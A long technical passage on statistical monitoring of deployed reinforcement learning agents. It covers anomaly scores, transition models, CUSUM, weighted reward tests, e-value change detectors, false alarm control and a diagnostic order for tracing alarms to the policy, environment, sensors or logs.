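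Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, check directly for unfamiliar inputs. They take the activations in the policy network's last hidden layer and calculate their mean and covariance separately for each action. An input is anomalous if its activations are too far from the nearest mean, after allowing for the covariance. If the activations for each action are normally distributed, a standard statistical table gives the threshold. The false alarm rate for a single input should then be no higher than planned, because the distance to the nearest mean can't exceed the distance to the mean for the correct action. This check needs access to the network's activations, and it detects changes in the policy's inputs, not in the policy itself.

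### Predicting the next state

The operator of a real agent rarely knows the transition probabilities, so the usual test of transitions uses a model fitted to reference data. *DEEDEE* (2025) describes the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model of Haider and colleagues as the state of the art. Mittag and colleagues compared this model with other methods and found it the most robust of those that account for the agent's action.

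The ensemble consists of several neural networks. Each one takes the current state and action and returns a normal distribution over the next state. The monitor draws several predictions ŝ′ from every network, compares them with the state s′ that actually followed, and keeps the smallest squared error:

score = min ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

Taking the minimum prevents ordinary randomness from causing alarms. In the maze, an agent that tries to go right from (1,1) may land on (1,2), (0,1) or (2,1). A hundred predictions drawn with the correct probabilities would almost certainly include all three squares, so a normal slip would score zero. If a jammed motor left the agent at (1,1), no prediction would match and the score would be 1.

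However, the minimum also hides changes in how often the normal outcomes occur. If the floor gets slipperier and each slip has a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the agent still lands only on predicted squares, and the score stays at zero. The transition sum would reveal this change easily, because its average falls from −0.64 to −1.05 per move, a difference of about five standard errors after 100 moves. But if the floor tilted so that every slip went to the left, with probability 0.2, the sum would have the same distribution as on the original floor. As with actions, the operator should therefore also count the individual outcomes.

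In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues set the ensemble's threshold at the highest score among normal transitions held out from training. This strict threshold still allows false alarms. With 10,000 held-out transitions and 1,000 new ones, if nothing has changed and the transitions are independent, each of the 11,000 is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that a new transition has the highest score, and so causes a false alarm, is therefore one in eleven.

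Conformal prediction gives more control over false alarms. It ranks each new score among the held-out ones and raises an alarm if the score is in, for example, the top 1%. The false alarm rate per transition then stays at or below 1% even if the model is poor, as long as new and held-out transitions are interchangeable when nothing has changed. *DEEDEE* describes detectors that combine conformal prediction with neural networks trained to generate normal transitions, but warns that these detectors are sensitive to model errors. A poor model has large errors even in normal operation, so a real change may not stand out.

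Another score could be the disagreement among the networks in the ensemble. Their predictions tend to differ for states and actions that are rare in the reference data. But this score doesn't compare the predictions with the state that followed. If gravity changed while the agent was in a familiar state, the networks would still make similar, wrong predictions, and the score would not reflect the change.

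A change in the policy can cause large prediction errors in any fitted transition model, just as a change in the environment can cause large errors in GPAction's predicted actions. In theory, a policy change should not affect the transition test, because it does not alter P(s′ | s, a). But a new policy may try actions that the old one never took in the same states, and the model must extrapolate to predict their results.

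Some devices don't have enough memory to store every step. Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest keeping a running total instead and comparing it with its expected value in the current state. In their example, a small drone moves at random among four places arranged in a ring. It uses 2% of its battery for each clockwise move and 1% for each anticlockwise move, and recharges fully at one of the places. In the long run, a drone found next to the charging station should have used an average of 4.5% since its last charge. A much lower battery level would suggest a fault. The check needs little memory, but the expected total depends on both the policy and the transitions, so it can't show which of them has changed.

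### Bipredictability

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, measure how predictable the interaction between an agent and its environment is. Their monitor needs only the observations and actions. It uses entropy, H, which is the average uncertainty about a quantity in bits, and mutual information, MI, which is how much of that uncertainty disappears when another quantity is known. If S is the observation, A the action and S′ the next observation, their measure, bipredictability, is

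P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

This P, which is distinct from the transition probability P(s′ | s, a), is zero if the observation and action reveal nothing about what comes next, and it can't exceed 0.5. For example, if S and A are independent coin tosses and S′ records both results, the mutual information is 2 bits and the entropies are 1, 1 and 2 bits, so P is 2/4. If the agent instead copies S into A, and S′ also equals S, the mutual information and the three entropies are each 1 bit, so P is 1/3.

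The monitor also tracks H(S′ | S, A), the uncertainty about the next observation once the current observation and action are known, and H(S, A | S′), the uncertainty about the current observation and action once the next observation is known. The fourth signal is the first quantity minus the second, and it averaged −0.56 in normal operation. Hafez and colleagues interpret this as greater uncertainty about the next observation, but by their formula a negative value means greater uncertainty about the current observation and action.

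Entropy measures how predictable the outcomes are, but not which outcomes occur. A move that succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.92 bits. If the agent instead slipped right with probability 0.8 and went straight ahead or left with probability 0.1 each, the entropy would still be 0.92 bits. The monitor would detect this change only if it also altered which states the agent visited or how often it took each action.

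Hafez and colleagues tested 21 agents trained to control HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. They froze the policies and ran each agent through eight 50-episode trials, each with a different change, for 168 trials in all. The changes included 10% stronger gravity, pushes to the body, and small amounts of noise in the observations or actions. Each change began in episode 15, and the 14 episodes before it served as the reference. The researchers divided every variable into three ranges and calculated the four signals over 300-step windows, starting a new window every 50 steps.

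P averaged 0.33 in normal operation, which Hafez and colleagues consider characteristic of agents that respond to what they observe. The short windows may also have contributed to this value. If no code for S, A or S′ occurred twice in a window, the mutual information and all three entropies would be log₂ 300, and P would be exactly 1/3 whatever the agent did. Some codes must have repeated in the real data, since otherwise all the remaining uncertainties would have been zero. But even six variables with three ranges each have 729 possible combinations, more than twice the 300 steps in a window. Such a bias would not make the monitor useless, because it would affect the reference and the new data alike.

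### Alarms in unchanged runs

The monitor raised an alarm if any of its four signals moved more than three standard deviations from its reference mean in any window after the change. This rule detected 89.3% of the changes, compared with 44.0% when the researchers monitored only the reward. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do a dedicated analysis of false positives on separate, unchanged runs.

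This omission matters because the rule creates many chances for a false alarm. A normally distributed value has a 0.27% probability of lying more than three standard deviations from its mean. The part of each trial after the change contains roughly 118 non-overlapping windows. If the values were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in an unchanged run would be 1 − 0.9973¹¹⁸, or about 27%, for one signal. With four signals, there would be 472 chances and the probability would be about 72%.

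The last column of the table gives a rough correction, which is not part of the paper. It estimates the share of changes that the monitor would have detected without chance alarms, calculated as (detected − expected) / (1 − expected).

| Signal | Changes detected | Alarms expected in unchanged runs | Detected after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 89.3% | 72% | 62% |
| Bipredictability, P | 73.2% | 27% | 63% |
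| H(S′ \| S, A) | 70.8% | 27% | 60% |
| H(S, A \| S′) | 69.6% | 27% | 58% |
| Difference between the two uncertainties | 69.0% | 27% | 57% |
| Reward | 44.0% | 27% | 23% |

On these assumptions, combining the four signals is no better than using P alone, although Hafez and colleagues conclude from the higher detection rate that the signals complement one another. Whether combining them helps is especially important for the ten agents trained with an algorithm called PPO, because the individual signals for these agents were about as sensitive as the reward and the paper attributes the monitor's advantage to the combination.

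The assumptions are only approximate. The fourth signal is calculated from two of the others, so the signals are not independent, and the actual false alarm rate could be lower than 72%. But the monitor also checks the overlapping windows, and it estimates the means and standard deviations from only 14 episodes. Both would make false alarms more likely.

However, chance does not explain all the results. P detected far more changes than the reward did, although both had the same number of opportunities for a false alarm. The monitor was also faster, with a median detection delay of 42 windows (about 2,100 steps), compared with 184 for the reward. About 45% of the trials therefore led to an alarm within 42 windows, while the same calculation gives only about 7% for an unchanged run. The monitor clearly responds to real changes, but 89.3% probably overestimates how many it detects. Running the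 same 21 agents for another 50 episodes without any change would have measured the false alarm rate directly.

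## Monitoring continuously and limiting false alarms

A 5% false alarm rate is tolerable if the operator runs a test once, but a monitor repeats its test for as long as the agent is in service. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in k tests is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

where α is the false alarm rate of a single test. With α at 5%, this probability is 64% after 20 tests and 99.4% after 100.

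The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted probability of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the total at 5% over 20 tests, the operator runs each one at 0.25%. But the operator must know the number of tests in advance, and the correction is too strict when tests share data. A monitor that tests the last 50 episodes 40 times per episode uses almost the same data from one test to the next. Over 50 episodes, it would have to run each of its 2,000 tests at 0.0025%, and the actual false alarm rate would be far below 5%. Greenberg and Mannor call the correction extremely conservative for this reason.

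An operator can limit the probability of a false alarm within a stated period, such as 5% per 50 episodes, or require a long mean time to false alarm. If false alarms occur at a steady rate, 5% per 50 episodes corresponds to a mean time to false alarm of about 975 episodes. The probability of at least one false alarm within 1,000 episodes is then 64%, because 1,000 episodes contain twenty 50-episode periods.

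### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 and that is still popular in quality control. It keeps a running total of the evidence instead of judging each batch afresh. Suppose the operator knows the transition probabilities before the change, P₀, and wants to detect a particular change, to P₁. After each move, the monitor updates the sum S:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(P₁(s′ | s, a) / P₀(s′ | s, a)))

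The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. The logarithm is positive if the move is more likely after the change than before, and negative if it is less likely.

Suppose the probability of a slip in the maze rises from 0.1 to 0.15 on each side, so the probability of a successful move falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Each slip then adds log(0.15/0.1) ≈ 0.41, and each successful move adds log(0.7/0.8) ≈ −0.13. The table shows six moves.

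| Move | Success | Slip | Slip | Success | Success | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.41 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The sum never falls below zero. Without this floor, a long healthy period would make it very negative, and evidence of a later change would first have to bring it back up to zero.

After the change, each move adds an average of 0.7 × (−0.134) + 0.3 × 0.405, or about 0.028 nats, to the sum. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.) In the healthy maze, each move subtracts about 0.026 nats on average, so the sum keeps returning to zero. A threshold of ln(10,000), or about 9.2, guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least 10,000 moves. The detection delay is then about 9.2/0.028, or 330 moves, which is roughly 35 episodes.

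The guarantee is loose here. With this threshold, a closer approximation for the healthy maze gives a mean time to false alarm of around 500,000 moves. An operator who simulated the healthy maze could lower the threshold to about 5.3, which would reduce that mean to about 10,000 moves and the detection delay to roughly 160 moves.

CUSUM also requires the operator to choose the size of the change in advance. If the slip probability rises to 0.2 on each side but the monitor is designed for 0.15, the delay with the threshold of 9.2 is about 112 moves, compared with 88 for a monitor designed for 0.2. Overestimating the change is worse. If the probability rises only to 0.12, the sum in the monitor designed for 0.15 still falls by 0.004 per move on average, so it does not tend to grow and detection could take a very long time.

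Successive moves need not be independent here, because the transition probabilities depend on the current square and action. If the operator does not know these probabilities, CUSUM can add up other scores, such as an episode's edit distance from a common path or the prediction error of a transition model. An allowance is subtracted from each score to keep the sum near zero in normal operation. The standard threshold formulas then assume that the scores are independent and identically distributed, but rewards within an episode are usually neither.

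### Weighting the rewards

Greenberg and Mannor's tests detect a fall in a frozen agent's rewards. The obvious score is the mean reward over recent episodes, but rewards at some time steps vary much more than at others, and rewards at different steps are correlated. Greenberg and Mannor therefore use a weighted sum, W·X, where X is the list of rewards and

W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹

Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards, estimated from the reference data, and 1ᵀ is a row of ones. The weight of each time step is the sum of the corresponding column of Σ⁻¹.

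Suppose an episode has two steps. The first reward has variance 1, the second has variance 4, and their covariance is 0.5. The rows of Σ are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 4), and the rows of its inverse are (4, −0.5)/3.75 and (−0.5, 1)/3.75. Summing each column of the inverse gives weights of 3.5/3.75 and 0.5/3.75, a ratio of 7 to 1. Only the ratio matters, so the score can be written as 7X₁ + X₂.

If both expected rewards fall by 1, the weighted score falls by 8. Its variance is 49 × 1 + 4 + 2 × 7 × 0.5 = 60, so it falls by 1.03 standard deviations. The plain sum, X₁ + X₂, falls by 2 and has a variance of 6, so it falls by 0.82 standard deviations. The plain sum would need 1.6 times as many episodes to match the weighted score's power. For example, if both rewards fall by 0.5 and are normally distributed, a 5% test on 20 episodes has a power of 75% with the weighted score and 57% with the plain sum.

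The weights are optimal if the rewards are normally distributed and fall by the same amount at every step. Greenberg and Mannor prove that, without the normality assumption, the weighted score is at least as powerful as the mean at detecting small uniform falls when the test covers many episodes. Its advantage over the mean grows as the eigenvalues of Σ become more unequal, which happens when the noise is concentrated at certain steps or in certain patterns.

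The weighted score can also be calculated partway through an episode, using only the part of Σ for the completed steps, so a large fault can cause an alarm before the first affected episode ends.

Many changes affect only part of an episode. For these, Greenberg and Mannor propose a partial-degradation test:

1. Subtract the reference mean from each reward, then multiply the resulting list by Σ⁻¹.
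2. Add up the results for each time step over the recent episodes.
3. Discard the highest of these totals and add up the rest.

The test keeps the lowest 90% of block values, which in HalfCheetah means 36 of the 40 blocks in each episode. An exactly optimal test would have to compare all 91,390 ways of choosing 36 blocks. Taking the lowest values is much faster and has nearly the same power against small changes, and large changes are easy to detect anyway.

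### Setting the threshold

Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold with a bootstrap, a method that simulates new data by drawing at random from recorded data. They draw whole episodes, for the same reason that a permutation test shuffles whole episodes:

1. Draw episodes from the reference, with replacement, and join them into a long healthy run.
2. Apply every test at every point where the monitor would apply it in service, and record the smallest p-value.
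3. Repeat this many times.
4. Choose the p-value threshold that 5% of the simulated runs would cross.

The table shows the settings for the three simulated tasks. At each test point, the monitor examines a short and a long window of recent episodes.

| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Episodes per run | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Episodes in each window | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
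| Test points per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Tests per run | 1,200 | 4,000 | 600 |

The simulated runs contain the same overlaps between tests as the real monitor, so the operator doesn't need a formula for them. The procedure can also set a common threshold for several kinds of test run in parallel. The procedure took about 30 minutes per task and test on one processor core, and the operator only has to run it once, before deployment.

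The individual p-values also come from a bootstrap, so with B random samples they can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1). If more than 5% of the healthy runs reach this minimum, the threshold equals the minimum, and the monitor can never raise an alarm. The operator then has to use more samples or accept more false alarms.

In a summary of the research, Greenberg names valid reference data as the other main assumption, besides the independence of episodes.

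### Rewards tests in three simulated tasks

Greenberg and Mannor tested frozen agents in altered versions of the three tasks. They changed control cost, gravity and mass. They also changed the pole length and added action noise in Pendulum, and changed leg size in Humanoid. Each scenario had 100 blocks of 30 or 50 episodes, with healthy episodes before every block, as there would be in deployment.

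In the unchanged environments, all the tests had false alarm rates close to the planned 5% per block. With 100 blocks, the standard error of a 5% rate is about 2.2 percentage points, so the experiment could detect a large error in the thresholds but not a small one.

In Pendulum, the simple mean test failed to detect a higher control cost even when the cost tripled. The variance of Pendulum's rewards can differ between steps by a factor of 100,000, so the noisiest steps dominate the mean and can hide a clear change at other steps. The weighted and partial-degradation tests detected higher control costs in Pendulum in every block, usually within a few episodes. They did equally well with higher control costs in the other two tasks and with noisy actions in Pendulum.

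The mean test sometimes did worse with more data. In HalfCheetah, rewards are noisier later in an episode, and in some scenarios the test had more power after 100 steps than after one or even ten full episodes of 1,000 steps. Using both a short and a long window also helped in HalfCheetah. The short window quickly detected a 30% increase in the control cost, but detecting a 10% increase required the long window.

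CUSUM also did badly, perhaps partly because of its settings. Greenberg and Mannor divided each reward by its standard deviation and used an allowance of half a standard deviation per step. If the mean reward falls by less than that, the sum does not grow on average, as with the small increase in slipping in the maze. They did not report trying a smaller allowance or applying CUSUM to the weighted rewards.

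The weights can also cause the tests to miss a fall in overall reward, or to raise an alarm when it has risen. When Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pole in Pendulum, some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly. The weighted test failed, and the partial-degradation test could not overcome the extreme differences in weight. Similarly, if the first reward in the two-step example rises by 0.3 and the second falls by 2, the total falls by 1.7, but 7X₁ + X₂ rises by 0.1. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pole, the tests raised alarms because heavily weighted rewards fell, although the mean reward rose.

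Greenberg and Mannor's solution is a mixed test, which runs the partial-degradation test alongside standard ones and uses the smallest p-value. The standard tests listed in their main text are the mean and Hotelling's test, a general test for a change in several averages, but the appendix lists only the mean. The bootstrap makes the shared threshold stricter to allow for the extra tests, so each test loses some power. The mixed test was the only one that coped with every scenario, including the longer pole, and it never did much worse than the best of its components.

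### Tests that are valid at any stopping time

The bootstrap limits false alarms within a period the operator chooses in advance. Tests based on e-values limit the probability of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs and whenever the operator looks at the results. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. As *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains, the simplest example is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an outcome after the change divided by its probability before.

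In the maze, the e-value is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 for a slip and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for a successful move. Its expected value on the healthy floor is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. Multiplying the e-values of successive moves gives an e-process. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An operator who raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the agent runs.

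Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, describe monitoring as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes everything they have on each move, at odds that are fair if the reference probabilities are correct. If they are correct, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so a large profit is evidence that the probabilities are wrong.

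If the floor is already slipperier when monitoring starts, the gambler's wealth reaches the alarm threshold of 20 after about ln(20)/0.028, or 106, moves. If the floor changes after 1,000 healthy moves, the wealth has fallen almost to zero by then, and the alarm comes about 1,020 moves after the change. A single e-process is therefore better for checking that a newly installed agent matches its reference than for detecting a change months later.

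The threshold of 1/α is also stricter than necessary for a limited run. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower it if the operator commits to a maximum number of steps. The false alarm limit may no longer hold if monitoring continues beyond that number.

An operator who estimates the transition probabilities from data will not get them exactly right, so Kurečka and colleagues accept only bets that are fair for every probability within a stated range. Suppose the healthy maze's total slip probability could be from 0.18 to 0.22. At 0.22, the maze bet has an expected value of 0.22 × 1.5 + 0.78 × 0.875 = 1.0125, so the monitor divides both payoffs by 1.0125. If the slip probability then rises to 0.30, the expected growth falls from 0.028 to 0.016 per move, and the wealth takes 190 moves instead of 106 to reach 20.

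The operator also has to decide what to bet on without knowing what will change. Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a line of 13 cells that tries to go left 90% of the time. Under the model, an intended move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, but in the real environment, wind pushes the agent to the right.

| What the monitor bets on | Mean number of steps to the alarm |
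|---|---|
| Optimal bets, with the wind known in advance | about 130 |
| The agent's coordinates | about 350 |
| How well outcomes match the model's predictions | about 1,200 |
| Every transition separately | about 2,100 |

Estimating every transition separately is slow because the same wind's effect has to be estimated again in each cell. Using coordinates allows the monitor to combine the evidence from all the cells. Kurečka and colleagues divide the money among 300 betting rules rather than relying on one, then add up the results, so the most successful rules come to contribute most of the total.

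The monitors were tested on 925 cases in 23 simulated environments, with 300 runs of up to 10,000 steps per case. The false alarm rate was below 5% in all 148 cases where the environment matched the model. A monitor given the true probabilities detected about 210,000 of the runs with a mismatch. Of these, the general-purpose monitor, which does not use coordinates, missed 5.0%, compared with 15.8% for a monitor that scored the model's predictions and 21.5% for one that learned every transition separately.

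The method requires the true probability of each next state, given everything that came before, to lie within the model's range. The steps need not be independent or form a Markov chain, and the environment may change over time. The number of states must be finite, and the operator has to supply a reliable range, which would be much harder for a robot with continuous sensor readings than for a maze.

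### Starting a new bet at every step

To detect a late change quickly, the monitor can let a new gambler start with one unit of money before every move. The resulting total is an example of an e-detector. If eₜ is the e-value of move t, the total wealth is

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × eₜ

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. CUSUM is closely related. Its sum is the logarithm of the largest individual wealth, counting the gambler about to start, which is why its threshold is ln(10,000) rather than 10,000. According to *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026), an e-detector with an alarm threshold of b has a mean time to false alarm of at least b.

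The total's false-alarm rate is closer to the permitted rate than CUSUM's is. In the healthy maze, the total grows by exactly one unit per move on average, because each new gambler brings one unit and no gambler expects a profit. The mean number of moves before a false alarm therefore equals the mean total when the alarm sounds. With a threshold of 10,000, that is between 10,000 and about 15,000 moves, because a single move can multiply the money by at most 1.5. The corresponding figure for CUSUM was around 500,000 moves.

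A long mean time to false alarm does not by itself rule out early false alarms, as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out. For example, a monitor that raised an alarm at once in half of all healthy runs and after 20,000 moves in the others would have a mean of about 10,000 moves. An e-detector can't behave like this because, if nothing has changed, its expected value after n steps is at most n, and the probability of an alarm within those steps is at most n/b, where b is the alarm threshold. With one step per episode and a threshold of 1,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 50 episodes is at most 5%.

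*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies e-detectors to deployed generative AI. One of its three datasets comes from a clinical AI scribe, a system that drafts notes of medical visits. The monitor repeatedly uses past observations to choose a feature that seems to have changed, then bets that the next observation will show more of that feature than the average in a calibration set of normal data. On all three datasets, monitors that adapted their choice of feature detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed feature at the same false alarm level.

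The method could also work on whole episodes. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route in 10% of calibration episodes, and the monitor bets half its wealth on the short route. Its wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.45 after a short-route episode and by 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.95 after a long-route one. If the true share rises to 40%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.118 per episode on average, so a monitor with a threshold of 1,000 detects the change after about 59 episodes.

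But if the true share was 15% all along and the calibration set happened to show 10%, the wealth grows even though nothing has changed. It reaches 1,000 after about 570 episodes, although the monitor is meant to run for at least 1,000 episodes on average before a false alarm. The guarantee of Zhou and colleagues therefore holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. They report good control of the mean time to false alarm with as few as 30 observations, but that mean is taken over possible calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set could still get false alarms much sooner.

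Their theory also assumes that the observations are independent. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows what can happen when a similar assumption fails. It examines a monitor that requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely if nothing is wrong, on models that adapt to their inputs while in use. This adaptation violates exchangeability. In 135 runs without any real change, a Shiryaev–Roberts detector with a threshold of 10,000 raised at least 193 alarms per run, with a median of 320. Even when its assumptions hold, the detector's guarantee covers only the time to the first false alarm, not the number of alarms after repeated restarts.

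### When episodes depend on one another

The table compares what each method assumes.

| Method | What the operator needs | Independence assumption |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on transitions | Probabilities before and after the change | None beyond the Markov property |
| CUSUM on other scores, with standard thresholds | Typical values and a size of change | Independent scores |
| Greenberg and Mannor | Reference episodes | Independent episodes; steps may depend on one another |
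| Kurečka and colleagues | A range of transition probabilities | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | A calibration set | Independent observations |

Episodes can depend on one another even if the agent starts each one afresh. Suppose the delivery robot completes ten episodes a day, and the weather gives returns from the same day a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the day's average return is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it would be with independent episodes. A bootstrap that resamples episodes individually would not capture this correlation, so a single one-sided test designed for a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 12%.

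The operator can correct this by drawing whole days instead of single episodes, as long as the days are independent. But a reference of 300 episodes would then contain only 30 separate days, so the operator may have to record for longer before the threshold is reliable.

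## Finding out what an alarm means

An alarm means that the new trajectories differ from the reference data more than they usually would by chance. It does not show what has changed or whether the change is harmful.

Before looking for a cause, the operator should confirm that something has changed. Suppose a real change occurs in 1% of monitoring periods, the monitor detects 80% of real changes, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of the other periods. Then 0.8% of all periods end in a correct alarm and 4.95% in a false one, so only about 14% of alarms follow a real change. If the operator repeats the test on fresh episodes and gets a second alarm, the probability of a real change rises to 72%.

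### Why states alone are ambiguous

Suppose an agent always moved right on an open floor where it never slipped, but in new episodes it moves down 20% of the time. The floor may have changed, so that the agent still tries to go right every time but slips down with probability 0.2. Or the policy may have changed, so that the agent never slips but chooses to go down with probability 0.2. Both explanations give the same Markov chain, so a log of states isn't enough to tell which is correct.

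Logged actions separate the two:

| Logged action and result | Agent that slips | Agent that chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "Right", moves right | 80% | 80% |
| "Right", moves down | 20% | 0% |
| "Down", moves down | 0% | 20% |

If these are the only two explanations, a single downward move with its logged action is enough to tell which is correct. Lee and Shim don't need logged actions in the maze because they know in advance that only the transitions have changed.

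Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, calculate what an observer loses without the actions. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For two policies in the same environment,

D(s, a) = D(s, s′) + D(a | s, s′)

The left side compares how often the policies produce each state-action pair. On the right, the first term compares how often the policies produce each move from one state to another, and the second compares the actions they use to make those moves. If only one action could have caused each move, the second term is zero and a log of states is enough. Robots rarely meet this condition. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand, in which countless combinations of joint forces produce the same change of pose.

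Their formula assumes that the environment hasn't changed, which an operator can't take for granted after an alarm. The chain rule of probability gives the same split for complete steps without this assumption, with D(s, a, s′) on the left side of the equation. For the slipping agent and the choosing agent, D(s, s′) is zero, so the entire difference is in the actions.

The log should also show whether the agent carried out its commands. In the stuck-actuator test of *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues record the commanded action and the executed action separately. If the command was to move right but the motors drove the agent down, the actuator is at fault. If the motors drove it to the right but it still moved down, the operator should suspect the floor or the position sensor.

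Hafez and colleagues propose using entropy to locate the cause. They expect disruptions in the environment to raise H(S′ | S, A), the uncertainty about the next observation given the current observation and action, and faults on the agent's side to raise H(S, A | S′). The first quantity is 0.72 bits for the agent above that slips and zero for the one that chooses, so it does separate them. But Hafez and colleagues count actuator noise as a fault on the agent's side, and if the log contains only commands, this noise raises H(S′ | S, A), just as a slippery floor would. They leave automated attribution to future work.

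### A diagnostic order

An operator can look for the cause in four steps:

1. Check the log and the software versions.
2. Replay the recorded states through the stored policy and compare the actions.
3. Compare the transitions for matching state-action pairs.
4. Inspect the sensors and the rewards.

The log is the first thing to check because an error there would spoil every later comparison. If a new logging program pairs each action with the state after it instead of the state before it, the policy and the transitions will both seem to have changed. The version check should include the settings of the low-level controllers. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for humanoid robots that learns what normal sensor readings look like. While setting it up, the team found badly tuned wrist controllers, which had caused no obvious failure.

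For the replay, the operator needs the exact inputs that the policy received. It is best to replay the reference episodes first. If the stored policy doesn't reproduce their actions, the replay itself is faulty. *ReplayRCA* (2026) applies a stricter version of this check to software agents. Before it tests a suspected cause, it repeats every recorded action and confirms that every observation matches the record byte for byte.

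*ReplayRCA* then replaces the suspect action and lets the agent continue. Because a restarted agent may succeed by luck, the method also runs a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues. The method requires a deterministic environment that can return to an earlier state, which rules out most physical robots. But a robot's operator can still use a placebo when replacing a suspect part, by comparing the result with a restart that keeps the old part.

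The third step compares only matching pairs for the same reason the delivery robot's operator should compare each dock separately. A new policy may take a robot onto slippery floors more often, which raises its overall slip rate even though no floor has changed. A real change shows up within a pair. For example, if going right from a certain square led to a downward slip in 100 of 1,000 reference attempts and 40 of 200 new ones, z is about 4.0. An operator who tests many pairs has to correct for the number of tests, and can't compare pairs that are missing from the reference.

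A faulty sensor can also produce different transitions, so the fourth step requires an independent measurement where possible. Checking each sensor separately may not be enough. Mittag and colleagues' *OOD-RL-Bench* includes another fault that shuffles some of the readings in time. Each sensor keeps its usual distribution of values, but the readings no longer fit together, as can happen when software mixes up its channels.

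*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) tests its diagnosis by repairing the input. Its method fits a transparent copy of a frozen walking policy, in which each sensor makes a separate contribution to the output. In one test, the sensor for the rear left thigh had a constant error of 0.3, and the method attributed 49% of the robot's abnormal corrections to that sensor. When the faulty reading was replaced with the healthy value for the same phase of the stride, the robot walked successfully in 16 of 16 fresh episodes, compared with 3 of 16 before the repair. This recovery is much stronger evidence that the sensor was at fault than the 49% figure, which attributes about half of the abnormal corrections to other sensors.

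The operator checks the rewards by comparing those recorded for the same state, action and next state. The table shows where to look after the second and third steps.

| Actions in the replay | Matching transitions | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Starting conditions, rewards, or a false alarm |
| Different | Same | Policy, exploration setting or hardware |
| Same | Different | Environment, actuators or sensors |
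| Different | Different | Errors in the log, or two changes at once |

A diagnostic procedure must also be able to conclude that none of the candidate faults is present. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) fits possible faults, such as a wrong mass or length, to a simulator's output. According to the paper, a procedure that always names the best-fitting fault would report a fault every time, even when the software is correct.

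Munn and colleagues use a multimodal language model to pick the most likely of 21 causes from the sensor evidence. They report 75% accuracy on 16 logs from a real robot. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time. With so few logs, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 93%. All 16 logs came from genuine failures, so the result doesn't show what the model would do after a false alarm. They intend the diagnosis as an aid and say that unclear or combined failures may still need an expert.

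### The cost of a policy change

If the policy has changed, the operator can calculate the cost without knowing the optimal policy. Let π be the reference policy, π′ the new one, and J the expected return. The advantage A^π(s, a) is the change in expected return if the agent takes action a once in state s and then follows π, compared with following π from the start. The performance difference lemma is

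J(π′) − J(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) E[A^π(s, a)]

The expectation is over the states and actions the new policy visits, with later visits weighted less. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits Kakade and Langford with one of the first statements of the lemma, in 2002. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) states it for two arbitrary policies, so neither has to be optimal.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. The advantage of a step is, on average, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the expected return under the old policy π. The proof multiplies this by γ once for every earlier step and adds up the results along a trajectory of the new policy. Each step's γV(s′) cancels the next step's −V(s), which leaves the return of the new policy minus the value of the starting state under the old one.

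For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the new policy's actions have an advantage of −0.1 in 5% of its visits and zero in the rest. The change in expected return is 10 × 0.05 × (−0.1) = −0.05.

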